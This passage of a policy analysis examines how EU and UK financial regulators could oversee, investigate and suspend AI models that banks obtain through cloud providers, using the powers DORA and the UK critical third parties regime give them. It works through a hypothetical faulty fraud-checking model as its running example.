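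It is less clear that every developer in this position is a subcontractor. If the developer runs the model on the cloud provider's machines and the cloud provider resells the service, the developer fits the description well. But the developer may instead license a copy of the model to the cloud provider, which runs it. DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services provided on an ongoing basis. The licence might count as an ongoing service if it comes with regular updates and technical support, but might not if the developer only hands over a file once.

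The UK Act is vaguer on this point. It allows the Treasury to designate a person "who provides services to" financial firms, and its test does not mention subcontractors. The Treasury could argue that a developer serves the banks whose requests its model answers, regardless of who bills them. A developer that only licensed a model file to the cloud provider could reasonably reply that the cloud provider was its only customer.

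If the cloud provider is already on the UK list, regulators could also ask how it tests a developer's updates before offering them to banks, because their rules require a designated company to manage the risks in its supply chain. This would work only if access to the model were among the cloud provider's systemic services. Even then, the duties would fall on the cloud provider, although the developer would still have to repair a faulty update.

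Some banks use a developer's model only indirectly. A bank may buy fraud-detection software from a specialist company that chooses the model and may access it through a cloud provider. Business Quarter notes that financial institutions must consider such dependencies even when their contract is with another software supplier. Two banks could buy competing products to avoid sharing a supplier and still end up with the same model.

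### Designating now or waiting

The best argument for acting soon is that designation is slow. The UK's process takes about half a year once it begins. In the EU, if the ESAs work from year-end data, a contract a bank signs in February 2027 would first count in the 2028 assessment. A regulator that waits until dependence is obvious may therefore have to wait another year for authority over the provider. AI use can change a lot in that time. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), ECB president Christine Lagarde said in September 2026 that most current uses involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies.

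The ECB has recommended that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A bank can keep a second model ready even if no regulator has designated its supplier as critical, but it cannot tell whether its competitors have chosen the same fallback.

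Early designation would also let regulators and a developer establish, before an emergency, whom to call at night, which old versions of a model remain available, and whether the developer can suspend one group of customers without affecting others. If AI companies are as interested in joining as Andries suggested, the ESAs may be able to start some of these discussions before any formal decision.

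However, the law requires evidence, and in April the Bank judged that advanced AI did not yet present systemic risk in finance. A Treasury designation based on that assessment would be hard to defend against a developer's objections. The assessment is eight months old, a long time in AI, but Lagarde's remarks in September do not show that it had become wrong. The Paris officials were also talking about developers likely to qualify in future.

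The market may also change before oversight begins. A bank that has prepared well might change AI models in weeks, whereas a cloud customer can take years to move its systems. The developer with the most banking customers when the ESAs collect their data could therefore have lost many of them by the time oversight starts. Regulators could later drop it from the list, but they would already have assigned scarce specialist staff to the wrong company.

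Another risk is that banks will treat designation as an endorsement. The FCA's distinction between designation and authorisation may help prevent this. If cautious banks still preferred a designated AI developer to its rivals, designation would increase the concentration that led to it. The same could happen with cloud companies, but banks already depend on them so heavily that designation is less likely to change their choices.

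The arguments for waiting are mostly against making a final decision on today's evidence. Regulators can still collect evidence now, including the names of the models behind banks' cloud and software contracts. In the EU, a voluntary application by a developer would be a sensible start. The developer could supply figures on its financial customers, and the ESAs could compare them with the registers. Neither set is likely to be complete, because a developer that sells through a cloud provider may not know which banks use its model, or for what.

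## What regulators can learn about a provider, and what they still cannot see

Once a technology company is designated as critical, financial regulators can demand its documents, question its staff and enter its offices. Before halting an AI service, a regulator would need to know who uses it and for which functions, what else would stop working, how fast users can switch to an alternative, and whether the model is the source of the fault. The EU and the UK designed their powers for examining a provider's resilience over months, so some of these facts are much easier to obtain than others.

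### What regulators can ask for

| Instrument | What it yields | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Register of information (EU) | Each financial entity's technology contracts and the functions they support | Once a year |
| Ongoing monitoring (EU) | Regular data from the provider, and conversations about incidents and new threats | Continuously |
| Information request (EU and UK) | Documents or explanations on a specific point | When needed |
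| General investigation (EU) | A detailed review of one area of risk | According to a yearly plan |
| Inspection (EU) | Records, data and systems, on site if necessary | According to a yearly plan |
| Self-assessment (UK) | The provider's own account of how it meets the rules | Three months after designation, then yearly |
| Mapping (UK) | The people, technology and subcontractors behind each systemic service | Within a year of designation, with later updates |
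| Scenario testing (UK) | Evidence that the provider could keep a service going through severe disruption | Regularly |
| Skilled-person report (UK) | An outside expert's findings | When needed |

In the EU, the providers' customers supply the registers, with each financial entity reporting its own to its competent authority, which passes it on to the ESAs. Under the European Commission's template, a bank lists the supplier, the type of service and the functions supported for each contract. For critical or important functions, it also rates how hard the supplier would be to replace. DORA separately requires a bank to tell its competent authority in good time about any planned contract for such a function. A supervisor may therefore hear about a new fraud-checking agent before it appears in the yearly data.

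The other EU instruments collect information from the provider itself. The European Supervisory Authorities' (ESAs') *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) describes several, some more intrusive than others. The Lead Overseer, the ESA responsible for a given critical provider, can choose between them. It can request information to clarify a particular situation without a formal investigation. The request can be a simple request or a decision, and only a decision exposes the provider to penalties for refusing. In a general investigation, overseers examine one area of risk, sometimes at several providers, and speak directly to the people concerned. An inspection covers the same ground more intrusively, and under DORA it can extend to any systems, networks and data that the provider uses to serve financial entities.

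DORA sets no fixed interval for inspections. The overseers assess each provider's risks once a year, decide how closely to examine it, and give it a plan for the year ahead. They also keep an internal three-year plan.

These powers are weaker outside the EU, where the Lead Overseer can inspect premises only if the provider consents and the host country's authority, once notified, does not object. Many of the engineers who could explain a faulty model work in the United States, so an inspection there would depend on voluntary cooperation. The ESAs can sign cooperation agreements with foreign authorities, but must first establish that those authorities' confidentiality rules are equivalent to the EU's, according to the EBA's *DORA oversight* page.

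In the UK, section 312P of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000) lets each regulator demand information that it reasonably needs to oversee critical providers. The power extends to "connected" persons, including other companies in the provider's group. Because the Treasury has designated subsidiaries, this means a regulator can ask an American parent company about update testing, as well as its designated Irish subsidiary. It may struggle to enforce an answer abroad.

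An independent AI developer that supplies a designated cloud provider is not part of the provider's group, so regulators would ordinarily have to get the developer's documents through the provider. If they suspect that the provider has broken the rules, they can appoint investigators, who may require answers from outsiders and apply for a warrant to enter premises. But a model can go wrong without any breach by the provider, and regulators then have no grounds to appoint investigators.

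UK regulators can also call for a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert such as a security specialist. This could be the most adaptable tool in either regime, because the regulator can choose the expertise to suit the problem.

The regulators' rules also require a provider, without being asked, to assess its own compliance, map what each of its systemic services depends on, and test how it would cope with severe but plausible disruption. It must share a summary of its yearly self-assessment with the financial firms that use those services. The first four cloud companies came under the rules on 13 July 2026, so their first self-assessments fell due in October, but they have until July 2027 to complete their maps.

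### How good the registers are

In 2024, the ESAs ran a trial of the EU's registers with volunteer financial entities. Of almost 1,000 registers, only 6.5% passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. DORA did not yet apply, and firms have probably improved since. But the checks could find only errors such as missing or inconsistent entries, so a register could pass all 116 and still omit a subcontractor the bank did not know about.

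How much gaps in the registers matter depends on how the data are used. The ESAs relied on the first full set of registers when they designated 19 providers in 2025, and even incomplete data would still show that thousands of firms use Microsoft. A list of firms to warn before a halt has to be more accurate, because nobody would tell a bank missing from it that its fraud checks were about to stop.

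Incident reports are another source of data on dependence, but reporting practices still differ between sectors and countries, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) notes in its summary of the ESAs' figures for 2025. A provider could appear to have more incidents in one country merely because firms there report them more readily.

### Finding the users and what they use it for

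Suppose the AI developer in the fraud-checking case discovers a serious fault in its model, and the ESAs want to know which banks use it. Six of the ten banks buy access through the cloud provider. Their registers show the cloud provider as the supplier and the developer, at best, as its subcontractor. The other four banks buy fraud-detection software from a specialist company whose product uses the same model. In their registers, the software company is the supplier, the cloud provider is one step further down the supply chain, and the developer is two steps further down.

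Banks have to list only the subcontractors that effectively underpin a service supporting critical or important functions. If two of the four software customers list no subcontractors beyond the cloud provider, a search for the developer's name finds eight banks. If the cloud provider runs the model under licence, the banks might not regard the developer as a subcontractor, and the search could find none.

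The registers also list the companies that provide services, but not the AI models firms use. The European Commission's template has 19 types of ICT service, including data analysis, software licensing and three kinds of cloud service, but none for AI models. The ESAs could therefore learn that a bank depends on a developer without learning which of its models or versions the bank uses. Because firms report once a year, a bank could also adopt a model and drop it between two reports.

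Checking the cloud provider's billing records would be quicker and more exact. A Lead Overseer could ask a designated cloud provider which customers had called a certain model in the past week, and the answer would identify the six banks and the software company, but not the four banks that use its software. To find those four, the authorities would have to ask every bank what its fraud software runs on, or ask the software company for its customer list, which they have no direct power to demand unless the company is designated.

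British regulators face a similar difficulty. The part of the Act on critical third parties creates no register, although regulators can use other powers to require contract data from the firms they supervise. They also have survey data. The three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK financial firms reported in 2026, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). This shows that the market is concentrated but doesn't identify which banks to call.

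Establishing what each bank uses a model for is even harder. EU banks keep a register linking each contract to the functions it supports, which may be enough for a specialised product. But a cloud contract can support dozens of functions. If a bank stores customer records, summarises loan files and checks payments under one contract, its register can show that all three depend on the cloud provider, but not which would stop if only the model were suspended. The provider's records may not help either, because requests to the model need not be labelled by purpose. The UK's mapping duty has a similar limit, because it covers what a provider's services depend on but not what customers use them for.

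Surveys do give regulators a general picture of these uses. DIGIT reports that, among the UK firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents, 80% had deployed agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and only 2% had broadly autonomous agents. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. An agent that releases or holds payments, as in the fraud-checking case, therefore seems unusual in Britain for now. If so, most halts would currently do less damage than that case suggests. A regulator would still have to find the few firms where a halt could do serious damage, which it cannot do from survey percentages.

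### What would stop, and how fast users could switch

In the EU's template, a bank rates the impact of discontinuing each service that supports a critical or important function as low, medium or high, or reports that it has not assessed it. These ratings would help a supervisor decide which banks to call first.

However, a rating gives regulators little information about how the harm would develop. A bank might choose "medium" because it could check payments by hand for a day, but its entry would still be "medium" on the third day, when the backlog had become serious. Each bank also judges the loss on its own. If ten banks hold payments at the same time, an eleventh that has never used the model may run short of cash because the money it expects has not arrived. The banks' entries are unlikely to cover this risk, because it arises from their dependence on one another.

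A provider's scenario tests can show whether a cloud company would restore a service after losing a data centre, and how long that would take. A deliberate halt is a different problem, because the provider is able to run the service but has to keep it off. A test of a halt would start with the model unavailable and track the effects on banks. Regulators could arrange one, but both the banks and the provider would have to take part.

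Effects outside finance are harder to see. The ESAs' guide excludes from oversight any issues with services that a critical provider sells to customers outside the financial sector. This is a sensible limit for a financial regulator, but a model that checks payments at ten banks may also answer calls for hospitals or help to schedule trains. A regulator that wanted the developer to switch the model off for everyone would know only part of the harm this would cause. An order covering only financial firms would avoid that problem, if the provider could reliably separate them from its other customers.

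According to Regulation Tomorrow, firms often limited the harm from the major incidents of 2025 by detecting and containing them in time. But most of those incidents did not involve a sudden loss of AI, so they are only partial evidence of how firms would handle one.

The EU's registers record how easily a bank could switch suppliers. The bank rates its supplier on a scale from easily substitutable to not substitutable. It also reports whether it has an exit plan, whether it could bring the service back in house, and whether it has identified an alternative supplier, which it can name. The ESAs could therefore count how many banks have named the same alternative and ask whether that supplier could take them all on at once, which no bank can judge from its own entry.

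The ratings are the banks' own opinions, and nothing in the register requires a bank to have tried switching providers. An exit plan for a cloud contract may also assume a year's notice. To prepare for a halt, a regulator would need to know how many hours a bank would take to put its second model into service, and the best way to find out is for the bank to switch to it on a quiet day. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some participants expected firms to find it harder to change AI providers as they embed models in agents throughout their core processes. A rating or test result could therefore be too optimistic a year later, even if the bank has kept the same provider.

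### Whether the model is at fault

When banks begin to miss fraud, the model is only one possible cause. A bank may have changed the agent's instructions, the data that reaches the agent may be incomplete, or criminals may have found a new method. Suspending the model would be a serious mistake in the first two cases. In the third, it might let more fraud through, because the older filters could be even less able to recognise the new method.

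To help separate these possibilities, investigators could take 10,000 past payments that the banks already know to be fraudulent or legitimate and run them through the model versions from before and after the latest update, with the same instructions each time. If the old version misses 20 frauds and the new one misses 200, the update is very probably to blame. If both miss about 20, investigators should look elsewhere, perhaps at the instructions or the data from the past few days. They would need to repeat the runs, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

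The banks have customers' payment records and know which payments were fraudulent. They often learn this only when a customer complains, perhaps weeks later, so the most recent records are the least reliable. Confidentiality rules may also slow the sharing of these records. The AI developer controls the older version of the model and may already have withdrawn it. If the cloud provider runs the model, it has the computers for the test and records of which version each bank used on which day.

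DORA may give overseers the power to obtain such a test from a designated company, since an inspection can cover the systems and data behind its services. But neither the EU nor the UK has designated a specialist AI developer. A regulator could quickly learn from a cloud provider whether the model was available, how fast it responded and when the version changed. Those records would help the regulator confirm an outage, but they are poor evidence of a bad decision because they look the same whether the model answers correctly or lets a criminal's payment through.

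If every bank using the new version of a model has the same problem, and banks using the old version do not, that pattern alone suggests the model is the cause. A regulator can find such a pattern by comparing banks, but it relies on the banks to detect their own errors and to know which version they were using.

### What firms know about the AI they buy

The best evidence on this is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's fourth survey with the FCA, published on 26 October. The survey was voluntary and covered machine learning in general as well as generative AI and agents, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. DIGIT reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 of them completed the full version, which had the detailed questions about agents.

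Outside suppliers provide a growing share of the AI that matters most to these firms. Third-party AI made up 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Its share of all AI systems rose more slowly, from 33% to 39%. The regulators warned that differences in respondents and survey scope limit comparisons between years, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

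The percentages also give some firms far more weight than others. Almost half of the respondents reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total. Because the 53% is a share of systems, not firms, it may largely reflect what a few big institutions buy. This matters little to a regulator concerned with the whole financial system, because a fault at those institutions would probably do the most harm.

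Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, against 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party AI, 81% relied on vendor assurances and their contracts. Firms rated their own knowledge, and those that answer a voluntary survey may be more interested in AI than the rest, so the true level of understanding could be lower than 24%. Still, the gap of 53 percentage points is too large to put down to differences in how firms read the question.

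| How firms understand and manage AI, 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Deep knowledge of AI they developed themselves | 77% |
| Deep knowledge of third-party AI | 24% |
| Reliance on vendor assurance and contracts for third-party AI | 81% |
| Difficulty applying their model-risk rules to vendors' models | 54% |
| Difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence | 49% |
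| Limited transparency as a major constraint on buying AI | 34% |

Part of the explanation may be the kind of AI that firms now use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of AI use cases. Generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems in 2026. The categories differ slightly, but the change is large. A bank that builds a small model to score loans can examine the data and test each input, but it usually sees only the answers from a general-purpose model that it rents.

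A regulator that learns mainly from firms has the same gap in its knowledge. Banks fill in the registers, write the incident reports and answer the surveys, so if a bank knows only what the vendor has told it, the regulator receives the vendor's account at second hand. That account may also look better supported than it is. Ten banks could each tell their supervisor that the developer tests every update for fraud detection, when all ten are repeating the same page of its sales material.

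The FCA found a similar problem. It spoke to around 140 financial firms during 2025 and concluded that they find it a "challenge" to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The FCA published its findings but set no new expectations for firms.

Direct oversight should reduce the problem, since a regulator can ask the supplier the same question and request the test results. But no specialist AI developer has been designated, so regulators have the least direct access to the companies that their banks understand least. Better contracts might help in the meantime. At the Bank's roundtables, several participants suggested that it bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. Those standards could include the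 right to know which model a product uses and to be told before it changes.

Firms could also do more with the access they already have. For example, a bank can count the frauds a model misses without seeing inside the model. Although 94% of respondents to the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported continuous monitoring of their AI systems or periodic reviews.

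### Staff and fees

Regulators need people who can understand what providers tell them. Under DORA, each of the 19 designated critical providers has its own joint examination team. Team members come from the ESAs, the competent authorities that supervise the provider's customers and, in some cases, the authorities responsible for network security. An ESA employee coordinates each team. The three ESAs have merged their oversight staff into one directorate, which should make it easier to compare providers and share scarce specialists.

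Borrowing staff from national authorities brings in people who know the banks, but in an emergency a national authority might want its best technology specialists back just when the joint team needs them most. DORA requires team members to have expertise in ICT and operational risk, but it does not mention AI. The Oversight Forum can seek advice from independent experts, and the ESAs are setting up a pool of them under rules that require the names of those hired to be published. An expert hired for a planned review may not be available within hours of an incident.

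In the EU, funding may limit oversight less than staffing does. Critical providers pay fees in proportion to their turnover, and these cover the full cost of overseeing them. A company that applies for designation pays a fixed €50,000 fee, which would be trivial for a large AI developer. But the ESAs must compete for AI specialists with companies that can pay far more than a public authority.

The UK has not yet decided who will pay for overseeing critical providers, or how much. On 24 November 2026, four months after oversight began, the Bank of England, PRA and FCA asked for views on how to recover the cost, with a deadline of 19 January 2027. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) lists four topics: the principles for charging, the measure on which to base fees, the fee model and the method of calculation. The regulators normally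 recover a new regime's annual costs from the companies it covers.

Regulators may also learn something about AI from the consultation. They have asked designated companies, and others that think they are likely to be designated, for data on their income from systemic services to finance. A specialist AI developer that responded would give regulators a figure for its business with UK financial firms, perhaps for the first time. But income is only a rough guide to dependence, because a bank might pay very little for a model that checks every payment it makes for fraud, and a great deal for an assistant that writes its programmers' code.

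Fees also affect how much regulators can ask for. When regulators consulted on the UK's rules, providers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information from their suppliers. Both positions were reasonable. Each extra report takes time that engineers could spend improving the service, and providers may pass the cost on to their customers. But the information that would matter most in a halt is fairly easy to prepare: a list of the models on offer, the financial customers of each, and a telephone number that is staffed at night.

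### Examining a company and examining a model

A resilience examiner checks whether a company is well run. At an AI developer, the examiner might check that it tests updates before release, keeps older versions available, can serve customers from a second data centre, and tells them promptly when something breaks. A developer could pass every check and still release a model that a criminal can manipulate into approving a payment. Somebody has to experiment with the model to discover that.

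Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

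Like a bank examiner, someone who works inside an AI developer for months can learn what questions to ask, which is difficult through written requests. Six people at one developer is also a substantial commitment, and financial regulators would find it hard to match at every company whose models banks use. But bank examiners have a legal right of access, whereas METR needs the agreement of the company it examines. Anthropic chose its evaluator and set the terms, and another developer could decline to admit anyone.

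METR also investigates different dangers, and is known for testing whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they might cause catastrophic harm. Its staff might understand a model's general tendencies very well without knowing how often it mistakes an honest payment for a fraudulent one, or which banks would struggle without it. A financial regulator has the opposite strengths, and would gain more from working with such evaluators than from trying to build the same skills itself.

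The law already allows this to some extent. A UK regulator could appoint a model evaluator as the skilled person for a report on a critical provider, and the ESAs could look for similar expertise for their pool. Such a report could begin with the models that designated cloud companies develop themselves, if those models form part of the services under oversight. For a case like the fraud-checking agent, the evaluator would also need to get the payment records, and the instructions given to the agent, from the banks.

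## What EU regulators can order under DORA

No financial regulator could use DORA to order the cloud provider to switch off the fraud-checking agent's model, even if the banks' records confirmed that the model had begun to release payments to criminals. The Lead Overseer examines the provider and can recommend changes, but the provider may decline them. Competent authorities can issue binding orders to stop using a service, but only to banks and other financial entities, so a provider could lose all its financial customers in the EU without receiving an order itself.

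The EBA is the Lead Overseer for all 19 designated providers, according to PwC Legal (2026), so it would write to the cloud provider while the banks' own supervisors wrote to the banks. Those supervisors help to staff the joint examination teams, and they also report serious problems they find with a provider, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' 2025 guide. But once the yearly oversight plan for a provider is in place, DORA allows them to take measures concerning that provider only in agreement with the Lead Overseer (European Union, 2022).

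### What a recommendation can cover

The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) lists four subjects for recommendations, though not exhaustively. They are a provider's security and quality practices, including how it rolls out patches and updates; contract terms that could create a single point of failure; planned subcontracting; and, under strict conditions, a request not to subcontract at all.

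In the fraud-checking case, the EBA could recommend that the cloud provider test each model update on past payments before releasing it to banks. It could probably also recommend a return to the previous version, which concerns both updates and quality. It would be harder to justify recommending that the provider withdraw the model altogether, because under Article 35 the Lead Overseer must minimise disruption to customers outside finance.

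The power over subcontracting could affect AI developers that no regulator has designated. The EBA can recommend that a cloud provider refrain from a new arrangement with a subcontractor outside the EU if the work concerns critical or important functions and the EBA sees a clear and serious risk to financial stability or to financial entities. This might keep a new American model out of the services the cloud provider sells to banks, but it would not remove a model already in them.

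Recommendations seem most useful before anything goes wrong. The EBA could ask the cloud provider to build a way to suspend one model for financial customers only, or to let banks label each request by purpose. Either would make a targeted halt easier, and the provider would have months to do the work. The procedure is slow for a live problem. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 3 December 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Article 35 explicitly covers patching, but a recommendation about it could still take months to have an effect.

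### From a recommendation to a suspension

Before it issues a recommendation, the Lead Overseer must consult the Oversight Forum. It must also give the provider 30 days to show how the recommended change would affect customers outside finance and to suggest ways to limit the harm. If the recommendation follows an investigation or inspection, the Lead Overseer must adopt it within three months of completing that work.

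The European Union's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022) then gives the provider 60 calendar days to say that it intends to follow the recommendation or explain why it will not. If the provider does not answer, or gives inadequate reasons, the Lead Overseer must publish its name and the nature of the problem, unless publication would do disproportionate damage or endanger financial stability. That exception might well apply here, because criminals could use a public notice about a weak fraud check to choose which banks to target.

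Read literally, the publication rule does not cover a provider that promises to comply and then does nothing. But under rules that the European Union (2025) adopted to supplement DORA, the Lead Overseer is expected to monitor whether providers follow its recommendations. It can also demand reports on what they have done.

The competent authorities tell financial entities about the risks the Lead Overseer has identified, and the entities must take those risks into account. If an authority thinks a bank has not done enough to address them, it notifies the bank that it may order a suspension. It can then, "as a measure of last resort", order the bank to suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the provider has dealt with the risks. Where necessary, it can order the bank to end the contract.

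A bank that has already moved its fraud checks elsewhere has dealt with the risk, so its supervisor has little reason to order a suspension, even if the provider has rejected every recommendation. But a bank that still depends on the model may have to give up the service over a fault that only the provider or the AI developer can repair.

### A timeline for the fraud-checking case

The table below shows how long this could take if the cloud provider uses all the time the law allows. In the slower version, the EBA investigates for 60 days (an invented figure) and then takes its full three months. In the faster version, it relies on what it already knows and sends the provider a draft on the day the fault is discovered. DORA does not clearly require an investigation first. Both versions assume that the banks' supervisors react on the day the provider's deadline expires.

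| Step | With an investigation | Without an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The banks discover the fault | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The investigation ends | Day 60 | None |
| The EBA sends the provider a draft | Day 120 | Day 0 |
| The EBA issues the recommendation | Day 150 | Day 30 |
| The provider's time to reply ends, and supervisors notify the banks | Day 210 | Day 90 |
| The second period of 60 days ends | Day 270 | Day 150 |

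Whether the second period adds any delay depends on an ambiguous phrase in Article 42(4). The authority must notify the bank of "the possibility of a decision being taken, within 60 calendar days" of the bank receiving the notification, if the bank lacks suitable contractual arrangements. This could mean that the bank has 60 days to improve its contracts before the authority may act. The purpose of the notification supports that reading, since a bank needs time to renegotiate with a global cloud company.

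The wording fits a waiting period less well, because it places the decision within the 60 days, and Article 42(6) requires only that a suspension follow the notification. The period therefore looks more like a deadline, though probably a soft one. No provision in the article ends the authority's power on day 61, and the authority could presumably send a new notification. In an emergency, an authority could reasonably defend an order made on the same day as the notification. A more cautious authority might wait, because the bank could well appeal.

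On that reading, the earliest suspension in the faster version comes on day 90, though it could come sooner if the provider refused the recommendation at once. Even then, authorities must weigh how serious the non-compliance is under Article 42, which is difficult while the provider still has time to comply. A provider that wants to delay a suspension can use its full 60 days.

In the earlier example, leaving the model on had an expected cost of £1.2 million an hour, or about £2.6 billion over 90 days. No bank would wait that long, and most would stop using the model for fraud checks within hours or days without being ordered to. The emergency would probably be over before a supervisor could order a suspension under Article 42.

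### Continuity and time to leave

A competent authority has to weigh several factors before it orders a suspension. These include whether the provider's failure to comply has helped anyone commit a financial crime, which would count heavily in this case, and whether a suspension would threaten the bank's ability to operate despite the bank's efforts to avoid disruption.

The authority must also give the bank the time it needs to change its contracts, carry out its exit strategy and move to another arrangement. A bank might need only a few hours to move its fraud checks if it has kept its older filters and the staff to run them, but it could need more than a year to move customer records stored with the same provider. The ECB (2026) found in March that some banks were behind in renegotiating contracts with technology providers and in planning for continuity, so they would probably need longer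 than they should.

The least prepared bank may therefore be allowed to use the faulty service for longest, which is a little perverse. Allowing extra time for an orderly departure is sensible when a weakness may never cause harm, such as a cloud company's reliance on one data centre. It makes much less sense when a model is losing money every hour.

Still, Article 42 has two features that a regulator would want in any halt. A suspension can be partial, so a supervisor could stop a bank from using the model for fraud checks while still allowing it for loan summaries. The suspension also lasts until the provider has addressed the risks in the recommendation, so the bank would at least know what has to change before it can use the service again. The provider must cooperate fully with the affected banks throughout.

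### Using the bank's own duties

Article 50 may offer a faster route. It gives competent authorities general powers to enforce DORA, including orders to correct a breach, stop conduct that breaches the regulation, and stop any practice the authority considers contrary to it. None of these powers requires a prior recommendation or a 60-day step.

The orders would still go to financial entities, or to the managers responsible for a breach. Article 50 probably does not cover technology providers, because Article 46, which sets out who enforces DORA, names supervisors for 17 groups of financial entities and leaves critical providers to the separate oversight rules. An authority might argue otherwise, since some of Article 50's wording refers to any "natural or legal person".

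A supervisor would also need to find that the bank was at fault. A bank that keeps using an AI agent it knows is releasing payments to criminals is probably failing in its duty to manage technology risk. That is harder to say of a bank that reacted promptly or could not yet have known. Several banks could therefore be using the same faulty model at the same time, with only some of them in breach.

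A court might also reject the use of Article 50 to make banks stop using a critical provider, because it would let a supervisor avoid every safeguard in Article 42, including the duty to allow time for an exit. An order about the bank's own conduct would be easier to defend, for instance that the agent must not release any payment unless a member of staff approves it. This would be a targeted halt, and in an emergency it would probably be more useful than anything in Article 42.

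How fast an authority could act depends on the country, because DORA lets member states decide whether it imposes these measures directly, works through another authority or applies to a court. Maximum fines for financial entities also vary. In a comparison by DLA Piper (2025), limits based on yearly turnover range from 5% in Spain to 10% in Sweden, and fixed limits range from €2 million in the Czech Republic to €20 million in Italy. Most member states combine the two.

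Supervisors can also get firms to do a lot without a formal order. In July 2026 the ESRB warned that the most advanced AI models could find and exploit security weaknesses faster than financial firms could respond. The ECB then wrote to the chief executives of the large euro area banks and required action plans by the autumn, according to Ropes & Gray. During an incident, a supervisor could send a similar letter with a deadline of hours instead of months, although a bank with no replacement for the model might be unable to meet it.

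### Penalties for withholding information

The Lead Overseer can compel a provider only through periodic penalty payments. Under Article 35, it must impose one on a provider that fails to supply information, submit to an investigation or inspection, or report on the steps it has taken after a recommendation. The penalty accrues daily, at up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, until the provider complies or six months have passed.

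A company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion has an average daily turnover of about €274 million, so the penalty could be up to €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. For a company of any size, the maximum is about half a percent of one year's turnover. That is a far lower percentage than a bank can face in Spain or Sweden, but a provider would have little reason to pay it merely to avoid handing over documents.

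Article 35 refers to the turnover of the provider, not of its group. If the ESAs have designated a subsidiary, the subsidiary's lawyers might argue that only its own turnover counts.

A provider faces no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. It must report what it has done, but it could truthfully report that it has done nothing. The pressure to comply has to come from publicity and from customers who might leave. For a cloud company with thousands of financial customers, that pressure could easily matter more than a penalty of half a percent of turnover.

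The penalties are also slow. Before imposing one, the Lead Overseer must wait at least 30 days after notifying the provider of what it must do, and must give the provider a hearing. If the EBA demanded the cloud provider's list of customers for the model on the first day of the incident and the provider refused, the EBA could not impose the first penalty until the following month.

Inspectors can seal a provider's premises, but only for as long, and as far, as the inspection requires. The seal is meant to protect evidence and does not give them authority to stop a service by turning off the computers inside.

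### Companies outside the EU

DORA puts pressure on foreign providers through their customers. Once the ESAs designate a company based outside the EU, financial entities may use its services only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. For the companies designated in November 2025, that period ended in November 2026.

This rule is the closest DORA comes to an automatic stop. It applies to every financial entity at once, without a separate decision by a supervisor. However, it is triggered only when a provider lacks an EU subsidiary, however faulty its service, and it gives everyone a year's warning. The large American cloud companies already had EU subsidiaries, so the rule posed little risk to them. A specialist AI developer might have to plan for it if the ESAs designated its US parent company.

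The subsidiary's main purpose is to make penalties enforceable, according to the recitals accompanying Article 35. It gives regulators a company within the EU to collect money from, but it does not settle the doubts Clancy and Pielichata reported in January 2026 about control over American groups.

The Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents, and only when it cannot learn enough from the provider's subsidiary or premises in the EU. If it cannot carry out such an inspection, it must rely on the facts it has and take the gap into account in its recommendations. A provider that keeps inspectors out may therefore receive a stricter recommendation than the evidence from an inspection would have supported. If a provider resists an inspection within the EU, the Lead Overseer must warn it that supervisors may require financial entities to end their contracts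 with it.

Foreign ownership hardly affects an order to stop using a service, because an EU bank has to obey its supervisor wherever the model runs. It matters more when the model needs repair, since that may require the cooperation of an AI developer in California that has never dealt with the European Banking Authority.

Cooperation with other regulators may help a little. Business Quarter reports that the ESAs signed an agreement in January 2026 with the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA on overseeing critical providers. The European Commission must review the subsidiary rule by 17 January 2028. That review does not have to cover the suspension procedure, although the Commission may add subjects to it.

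### Whether DORA contains an off switch

Article 42 resembles an off switch in some ways. A suspension can be complete and can last indefinitely. If supervisors across the EU all ordered one, a provider could be shut out of European finance. The ECB directly supervises the euro area's significant banks and could decide for all of them, so this would not require agreement among hundreds of separate authorities.

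DORA also gives supervisors some help in coordinating. The three ESAs are to coordinate any action that Article 42 may require. If a provider's refusal could harm a large part of the sector, and supervisors' warnings to individual banks have not produced a consistent response, the Lead Overseer may send the supervisors an opinion on what to do. The opinion is neither binding nor public, but a supervisor that ignored it would be asked to explain why if its banks later lost money.

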